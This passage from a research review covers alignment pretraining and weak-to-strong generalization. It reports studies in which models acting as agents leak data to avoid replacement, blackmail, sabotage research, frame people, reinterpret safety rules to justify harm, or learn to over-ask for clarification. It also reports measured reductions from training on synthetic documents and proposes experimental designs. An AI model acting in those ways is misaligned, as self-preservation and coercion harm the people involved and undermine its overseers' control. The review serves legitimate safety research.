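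Li and colleagues then tested a more serious problem by making the model an email agent at a company. The model could find out that it was about to be replaced and take a harmful action, such as leaking data, to prevent this. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and encouraged calm about shutdown. The fine-tuning conversations were short and involved no tools.

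| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of harmful actions. Neither the documents nor the conversations came close to the combined result on their own.

The documents also reduced the number of conversations needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many conversations to reach a comparable result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many, or a tenth if the conversations included written-out reasoning. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. We would expect this if documents change the prior odds, because prior odds matter less as evidence accumulates. But by then the model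 took almost no harmful actions with or without the documents, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI left out safety training, so its models never received the examples that had to follow the documents in Li and colleagues' work. Li and colleagues also used documents that explained one specification, while Tice and colleagues used stories about many different AIs.

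### Rules and the reasons for them

Li and colleagues wrote three versions of a specification with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the reasons for each, and the third broke them into many detailed subrules and was as long as the version with reasons. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

Adding either subrules or reasons to the bare rules led to fewer harmful actions. Both also reduced policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm, and reasons reduced it more than subrules did. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. In Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

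Kutasov and colleagues found that including reasons had a larger effect in chat fine-tuning. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also contained more of the assistant's thinking about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

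An assistant that leaves a rival system alone could be following a principle or just attending to its next task. A transcript that shows only the action fits both explanations, just as the cheese preferences fit several values. Including the reason rules out most of the alternatives. The researchers got even better results from a dataset where users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice had as much effect as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts of the assistant resisting temptation, although the advice had little in common with the test.

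### Knowing a norm before following it

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude was acting out the kind of story it had read in pretraining, because it misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So they trained the base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs follow it, then on a small set of ordinary chats. A large set of these documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

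Models that could recite the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they hadn't simply memorized it. But they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as did Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a lot about an assistant from documents without fully taking on that character.

The gap between knowledge and behavior was wider in an experiment on Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training the model on documents in which Gemini has certain good traits, then on chats that demonstrate them. The documents were much more effective than the chats at teaching the model to name the traits, but the first versions that could name them didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the safety tests, often by more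 when trained on both documents and chats.

Getting the documents to work took the team many weeks, and early attempts often damaged the model's general abilities. Results improved after the team started from a pretrained model instead of a post-trained one and described the traits more fully, including when a trait shouldn't apply. In one early set of chats, the assistant often asked users to clarify unclear questions. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification even about "What is 1+1?"

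Google DeepMind attributes this to a lack of contrast. If every example calls for a trait, a model can lower its loss by always showing the trait, without learning to recognize when it is called for. A corpus that contained only refusals could similarly teach a model to refuse regardless of the request.

In another study described by the University of Oxford, models midtrained on a constitution did better than a control model on familiar and new safety questions and were less likely to blackmail. Some advantages faded when the models faced pressure or conflicting values. Including material about the constitution in the training text mattered more than how the researchers structured it, which would also be expected if the main effect is on salience.

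### Whether seeding improves later supervision

Synthetic documents can improve a model's final behavior directly or by making later supervision more effective. To separate these effects, researchers have to apply the same supervision to a model trained on the documents and to one that wasn't, then compare how much each model changes.

On this comparison, the best-known result from Tice and colleagues is a direct change in behavior. The model with alignment documents made 9% misaligned choices before post-training and 9% afterwards with the prompt asking for good conduct. Over the same stages, the unfiltered model went from 45% to 34%, so the gap between the two narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25. The model with misalignment documents improved more, from 51% to below 34%. This is a small piece of evidence that the misalignment documents made supervision more effective, but it comes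 from a single training run of each model.

Most of the other results also mix the two effects. The implanted facts and the choices of OpenAI's models on the article questions changed without supervision aimed at them. The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% is also mostly a direct effect of the documents, because it came after ordinary chat training that was the same with and without them. But Kutasov and colleagues also trained some models further with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The benefit of the documents lasted, and the researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

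The cheese experiment is the clearest evidence that text seen before supervision can determine what a model learns from that supervision. The reduction in the number of conversations needed also supports this. Needing fewer conversations might be especially useful with weak labels, because if the student has already been trained on text about the right concept, training could stop before it learns the supervisor's systematic mistakes.

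However, these experiments used carefully written examples, while a weak supervisor would get some wrong. In the cheese data, the intended value and its rival fit every example equally well. Systematic mistakes would make the rival fit better, and a modest amount of seeding might not overcome that.

Reward hacking is a similar problem, because a flawed reward consistently favors the wrong behavior. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to reduce the risk that a model learns to exploit its rewards in training environments that encourage doing so.

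## Testing whether prevalence predicts weak-to-strong recovery

A proper test of the hypothesis has to both change the pretraining text and measure how much of a performance gap weak labels recover. Some researchers have done only the first, and others only the second. Existing results on different tasks can't establish whether safety traits recover less than capability traits, but they show what such a test would have to control for.

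### Safety traits in existing experiments

Burns and colleagues plot each of their 22 language tasks separately in an appendix, but they hide the task names, so the plots can't be used to compare the four ethics tasks. With the confidence loss, students recovered nearly the whole gap on many tasks, even from the smallest supervisors. On others, the loss barely helped or made results worse, for example where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels.

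EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the experiment with open models. Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, which included the original ones and a few more. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of them, by widely varying amounts. On the other four, the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all had an AUC above 0.999, which left no gap to recover. Three of these four came from the ETHICS benchmark, and the fourth was a set of science questions. A model with half a billion parameters shouldn't score that high on such questions, so something in the prepared data may have revealed the answers. Only one ETHICS dataset remained, which is too few for a comparison.

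Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024) chose safety tasks for *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*. The first task was to label requests as safe or unsafe. GPT-2 small supervised GPT-2 medium, using 6,421 unsafe requests and 5,047 safe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, so the PGR was 0.18. ChatGPT wrote some of the safe requests, so the models may have partly learned to recognize its style.

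In the second task, models continued sentences from web pages, and an automated scorer rated how toxic the continuations were. Average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model (lower is better). The student therefore closed 0.037 of the 0.059 gap between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 0.63. The paper gives the PGR as 0.373, which is actually the share of the gap that remained. The student also beat its supervisor on the third task, deciding whether a passage from a privacy policy is relevant to a question, but that task tests legal reading more than conduct.

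The table sets these results beside earlier ones. It leaves out the confidence loss and the methods that AI agents discovered.

| Task | Kind of trait | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks (Burns and colleagues) | Mostly capability | 20% to over 50%, depending on model size |
| Chess puzzles (Burns and colleagues) | Capability | Near 0% to over 40% |
| Checking math and code (Wen and colleagues) | Capability | About 20% with most methods |
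| Preferences over chat answers (Wen and colleagues) | Mixed | 23% with the best method |
| ChatGPT preference data (Burns and colleagues) | Mixed | About 10% |
| Spotting unsafe requests (Ye and colleagues) | Safety | 18% |
| Writing less toxic text (Ye and colleagues) | Safety | 63% |

Neither kind of trait consistently shows lower recovery. The two safety results differ by more than a factor of three. The higher one is for toxicity, which is labeled often in ordinary text, so their order matches the hypothesis. But one task is classification and the other is writing, and Ye and colleagues used GPT-1 as well as GPT-2 for the toxicity task, so the difference could have many causes.

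Yao and colleagues provide a fairer comparison because they applied the same procedure to harmlessness and helpfulness. Recovery followed a similar course on both tasks. But both tasks involve judging an assistant's answers, so under the hypothesis both concepts should be rare in the models' pretraining text.

### Fairness, robustness and privacy

Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, tested whether a student can exceed its supervisor in trustworthiness as well as in accuracy. A Pythia model with 14 million parameters supervised one with 410 million. The team measured four properties:

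- Fairness was the difference between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income from census data.
- Robustness to style was accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences reworded in, for example, Shakespearean English.
- Robustness to attack was accuracy on six language tasks after small changes designed to mislead the model.
- Privacy was how little the model reproduced of the Enron company's emails when given the beginning of one.

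For each property, they used a training technique that encourages it, such as a penalty for unequal predictions. They applied the technique to neither model, to only the supervisor, or to both. The table shows when the student did better than its supervisor.

| Property | Neither model | Supervisor only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | No | No | Yes |
| Robustness to style | Yes | Yes | Yes |
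| Robustness to attack | Yes | No | Yes |
| Privacy | No | No | No |

Most of this apparent evidence that some safety traits resist weak supervision has little to do with salience. The labels in the fairness test indicate only who earns a high income, so they give the student no reason to pick out the concept of equal treatment, however often it occurs in pretraining text. Once the student's own objective penalizes unequal predictions, the student no longer has to infer anything about fairness from the labels.

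The privacy result arises instead because larger models memorize more of their training data. Even with the technique applied to both models, the student reproduced 26% of the withheld text, compared with 14% for the supervisor. The ceiling model was also no more private than the supervisor, so there was no gap to recover and PGR is not meaningful here.

A low PGR can result from a good supervisor as well as from a concept that is hard to elicit. In tests of robustness, training only the supervisor to resist attacks raised its accuracy from 71% to 78%. The student also improved, but by less, and did not beat the supervisor.

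### Pretraining leakage

Burns and colleagues worry that the student models had already seen people do the tasks during pretraining, which would make elicitation artificially easy. They call this pretraining leakage. For example, web forums very likely contain simple science questions much like those in one of their datasets, along with answers.

If leakage makes recovery easier, and some tasks leak more than others, then prevalence should explain part of the variation in recovery between tasks. The math and code tasks of Wen and colleagues fit this prediction, since they were built to resist memorization and most methods recovered little of the gap. But the team also made the tasks difficult in other ways, which could also explain the low recovery.

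Chess fits the prevalence hypothesis less well. The GPT-4 pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the students had seen a lot of good chess, yet large students learned little from very weak supervisors. One possible reason is that the puzzles ask for the best move, while the games record the moves people made and may seldom reveal which move was best. Anyone measuring prevalence therefore has to decide whether to count all chess text or only text that identifies the best move.

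In their image experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to remove leakage directly by using DINO models, whose pretraining used no category labels. The larger DINO model recovered about 42% of its gap. A smaller one scored 60.7%, compared with 56.6% for its supervisor and a ceiling of 63.7%, so it recovered 57.8% of its gap. The smaller model has the higher PGR even though it gained 4.1 points over its supervisor and the larger one gained 7.6.

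Recovery therefore doesn't require explicit labels in pretraining. This rules out a strong version of the hypothesis, in which weak labels can elicit only what the pretraining data labeled, but more labeling could still make recovery more complete. DINO's training images may also have carried some information about the categories, since people had collected them to illustrate particular ones.

Burns and colleagues also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt works best when it resembles text the model assigns high probability. The hypothesis therefore makes another prediction that is easy to test. If researchers put weakly labeled examples in a prompt and also fine-tune on them, prevalence should be more closely related to recovery from prompting than to recovery from fine-tuning.

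### Choosing tasks that separate safety from rarity

Sentiment is a common capability concept and assistant refusals are a rare safety concept, so comparing them can't separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of concept type. An observational test needs both common and rare concepts of each type.

| | Common in ordinary text | Rare in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Is this review positive? Is this article about law? | Is this move legal in an obscure board game? Does this knitting pattern have the right number of stitches? |
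| Safety | Does this comment insult someone? Is this character cruel? | Should an AI assistant decline this request? Is this AI agent avoiding oversight? |

If prevalence determines recovery, weak labels should elicit the two common groups well and the two rare groups poorly. If something about safety itself makes a trait hard to elicit, recovery should be lower for insults than for reviews, even though text contains many labels for both.

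The student should be a base model whose pretraining corpus is public. OLMo-7B is a good choice because its developers released its corpus, Dolma, and because its family includes a smaller model that can act as supervisor. Every task should have the same format, the same number of weak labels, and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

### Estimating how often text reveals a concept

In corpora of this size, researchers can count exact phrases with Infini-gram or with the tool behind *What's in My Big Data?*, which can also find documents that contain several terms. Both tools are useful for a concept with a distinctive vocabulary, such as a board game, and for finding copies of the test questions in the corpus. Researchers should replace any questions they find there, because a model could answer them from memory without having learned the concept.

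Norms need a classifier, and for rare concepts the classifier's mistakes can swamp the real cases. Suppose one document in 100,000 shows someone declining a dangerous request. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 101 documents in 100,000, of which about 100 are mistakes. The standard correction is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

where $p$ is the true share, $q$ is the share flagged, $t$ is the share of real cases that the classifier catches and $f$ is the share of other documents that it flags. In this example, an error of just 1% in the estimate of $f$ changes $p$ by about as much as its true value. A better way is to have people read a sample of the flagged documents and count the real cases among them, then read a sample of unflagged documents with related vocabulary to estimate how many the classifier missed.

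The definition of an implicit label matters even more than the classifier. Text about harm could be thousands of times as common as requests paired with refusals, and researchers who chose between these counts after seeing the results could make almost any set of tasks fit the hypothesis. They should therefore write down in advance what counts as an implicit label for each task. For refusals, as argued earlier, that should be the request and the refusal together.

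### Measuring salience and recovery

The hypothesis is that salience links pretraining text to recovery, so researchers have to measure salience separately, before training the student on any weak labels. They could use description length, or give the model examples that fit two rules and check which rule it follows. These measures don't always agree, so researchers would have to choose one in advance or report both.

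A third measure could come from a method EleutherAI tried for improving recovery. After training a student on weak labels, the team had it relabel its training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. They did this twice, with no consistent gain. They expected that after many rounds a student would settle on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task. How quickly students drift from the intended concept would then indicate how salient that concept is to them.

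For recovery, the obvious analysis is to regress PGR on the logarithm of prevalence. A small change makes it more reliable:

$$S_i - W_i = (\beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} P_i + \beta_2 Z_i)(C_i - W_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $S_i$, $W_i$ and $C_i$ are the scores of the student, the supervisor and the ceiling model on task $i$; $P_i$ is prevalence; $Z_i$ is 1 for a safety trait and 0 otherwise; and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The first bracket is the predicted PGR. Because the equation multiplies by the gap instead of dividing by it, tasks with a narrow gap have little influence on the result.

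If $\beta_1$ is 0.05, each tenfold increase in prevalence adds 5 percentage points to the share recovered. With the frequencies assumed earlier, one token in 200 for sentiment and one in 10 million for the wording of refusals, this would put sentiment about 23 points ahead. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the difference between safety and capability traits that prevalence can't explain.

### Other reasons a task might recover poorly

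The simplest problem is a narrow gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 72% and the ceiling is 75%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.33. With 1,000 test examples, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 0.46 in PGR. With a gap of 30 points, the same standard error is about 0.05 in PGR.

Prevalence can also by itself narrow the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model, because both learned from the same corpus. A small model may already be good at classifying sentiment and bad at recognizing when an assistant should decline. To control for this, researchers could adjust the number of correct labels each supervisor trains on until all of them score about 70%.

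When people disagree about the labels, the ceiling is lower and every score is less certain. If safety tasks have noisier labels than capability tasks, recovery may appear lower on them for that reason alone. It would help to have several people label each test example and keep only the examples they agree on, but this would also remove many of the borderline cases where an assistant's policy matters most.

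Difficulty is another possible confound, since people write a lot about things that are easy to judge. Burns and colleagues measured an example's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that consistently gets it right after training on correct labels. Researchers could use this measure to choose examples of similar difficulty from common and rare concepts.

The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes may matter most. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues took correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's error rate. Depending on the version, they flipped the labels of random examples, the longest examples, the shortest, those the ceiling model was least sure about, or those it was most confidently right about. Recovery differed widely between versions, although every set of labels was equally accurate. When the longest examples had the wrong labels, students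 learned that pattern much faster than they learned a real supervisor's mistakes.

As a control based on that experiment, researchers could flip the labels of the longest fifth of examples in every task. Each intended concept would then compete with the same alternative, a rule based on length, so differences in recovery would depend much less on each supervisor's particular errors. Real supervisors don't make mistakes like this, so the test should also include a version with their labels.

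Shortcuts in the data can also inflate recovery. Wen and colleagues balanced their coding data so that a problem's difficulty would not reveal the answer, and collected solutions from several models so that no single style would reveal it either. Their AI agents still learned to group solutions by the model that wrote them and to work out which groups were more often correct. In the math data, the agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually right. A student could use such patterns to recover much of the gap even if it had no salient concept of correctness.

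### How many tasks the test needs

With few tasks, even a real relationship can easily go undetected. Statisticians describe this in terms of power, the chance of finding a statistically significant result when the effect is real. For a correlation $r$, the approximate number of tasks needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%. With 22 tasks, the true correlation would have to be about 0.57. With 40 it would have to be about 0.43, and with 100 about 0.28.

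Measurement error increases the number of tasks needed. Detecting a true correlation of 0.6 between log prevalence and PGR would take only 20 tasks if both were measured perfectly. If 30% of the variation in each measurement is noise, the observed correlation falls to about 0.42, and detecting it takes about 42 tasks. Related tasks, such as four from the same ethics benchmark, also provide less information than the same number from different sources.

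EleutherAI had this problem when it tested whether the confidence loss helps. Training with the loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant ($p = 0.135$). Testing whether prevalence predicts recovery is harder because it requires comparing different tasks, whereas EleutherAI compared two methods on the same tasks.

Researchers could get more data from each task by testing students at several pretraining checkpoints. If they added sentiment, topic and the rarer capability tasks to the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the hypothesis would predict that students beat their supervisors on common concepts earlier in pretraining than on rare ones. The order of Pythia's training data is public, so researchers could also count how many implicit labels for each concept the model had seen by each checkpoint. Difficulty would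 still confound the results, because models may also learn easy concepts earlier.

### Changing the corpus and keeping the weak labels

Even a strong correlation between tasks could come from something that makes a concept both common in text and easy to learn. Changing the corpus while keeping the task the same avoids this. Earlier studies have pretrained matched models with different amounts of text about harm or about AI, so the missing part is mainly the weak supervision. A suitable experiment could work like this:

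1. Remove as many refusals as possible from a corpus. Then write documents in which people or assistants receive dangerous requests, some of which they decline and some of which they help with.
2. Pretrain several models that differ only in how much of this text they see, from one token in 10 million to one in 1,000. Fill the rest of the allowance with synthetic documents of the same style on an unrelated subject.
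3. Have a single supervisor, trained on an unchanged corpus, label one set of examples for harmlessness and another for sentiment.
4. Fine-tune every model on these identical labels, and fine-tune a second copy of each on correct labels to find its ceiling.

The documents should include both people who help with dangerous requests and people who decline, since the model needs contrasting examples to learn the concept. The filler controls for the possibility that any synthetic text would help. Sentiment is a second control, because if recovery rises equally on both tasks, the added text has probably improved the model in general.

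The added text might also teach the model to judge harmlessness without any labels. A model that was already good at the task could then appear to have learned it from the weak labels, so researchers should test each model with a plain prompt before fine-tuning and report the raw scores along with PGR. Small models may need a larger share of relevant text before they learn anything, so researchers also have to test a wide range of amounts.

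The main obstacle is compute, because each amount of text requires several pretraining runs. If PGR varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a PGR difference of 0.2 between two amounts of text takes about four runs of each, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 16 of each. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less compute, but it doesn't measure how much the results depend on chance in pretraining. Adding the documents in midtraining would also take less compute, though the results might not apply to text that a model sees from the start.

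### Base models from before and after ChatGPT

The spread of text written by AI assistants since 2022 provides a natural experiment. Researchers could repeat the reward-modeling task on base models trained before and after ChatGPT's release, using the same weak labels from an older supervisor. To isolate harmlessness, they would use pairs of answers that are equally helpful and differ only in whether they assist with something harmful.

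Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a rise in recovery on harmlessness is informative mainly when compared with the rise on sentiment or topic. If recovery went from 15% to 45% on harmlessness and from 50% to 60% on sentiment, harmlessness would have risen by 20 percentage points more. Pairing a large old model with a smaller new one of similar general ability would make the comparison fairer.

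Two problems remain. A newer model may have learned about refusals from instruction data in its pretraining mix instead of from the web. That would still be an effect of pretraining text, but outsiders couldn't estimate how common that text is. Newer corpora may also contain the HH-RLHF comparisons, which Anthropic published in 2022, so the test would need newly written ones.

### Results that would refute the hypothesis

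Different results would count against different premises.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Recovery rises with prevalence, and safety traits follow the same line as capability traits | The hypothesis is right, and safety traits are hard to elicit only when they are rare |
| Safety traits recover less than capability traits of equal prevalence | Something else makes them harder, such as disagreement or dependence on context |
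| More text about a norm makes it more salient but doesn't improve recovery | Salience matters less than the supervisor's mistakes |
| More text about a norm changes neither salience nor recovery | Frequency doesn't control salience over the range tested |
| Harmlessness recovers as fully as sentiment in a model from before ChatGPT | Older writing about harm is enough, so the rarity of assistant norms doesn't matter |

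A weak correlation across 22 tasks would not refute the hypothesis, because a test that small would miss most moderate effects. The matched pretraining runs could refute it for refusals, the case it was meant to explain. This would require that a 10,000-fold increase in text about refusals leave recovery on harmlessness unchanged, with enough runs to rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points. The experiment would also have to show that it could detect an effect, for example by raising recovery on a rare capability concept after adding text about that concept.

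The result in the last row of the table would take the least work to look for. Pythia's corpus predates ChatGPT, and Yao and colleagues have already run the harmlessness half of the experiment on that model. Someone would only have to add sentiment and topic, with supervisors of equal accuracy and similar gaps.
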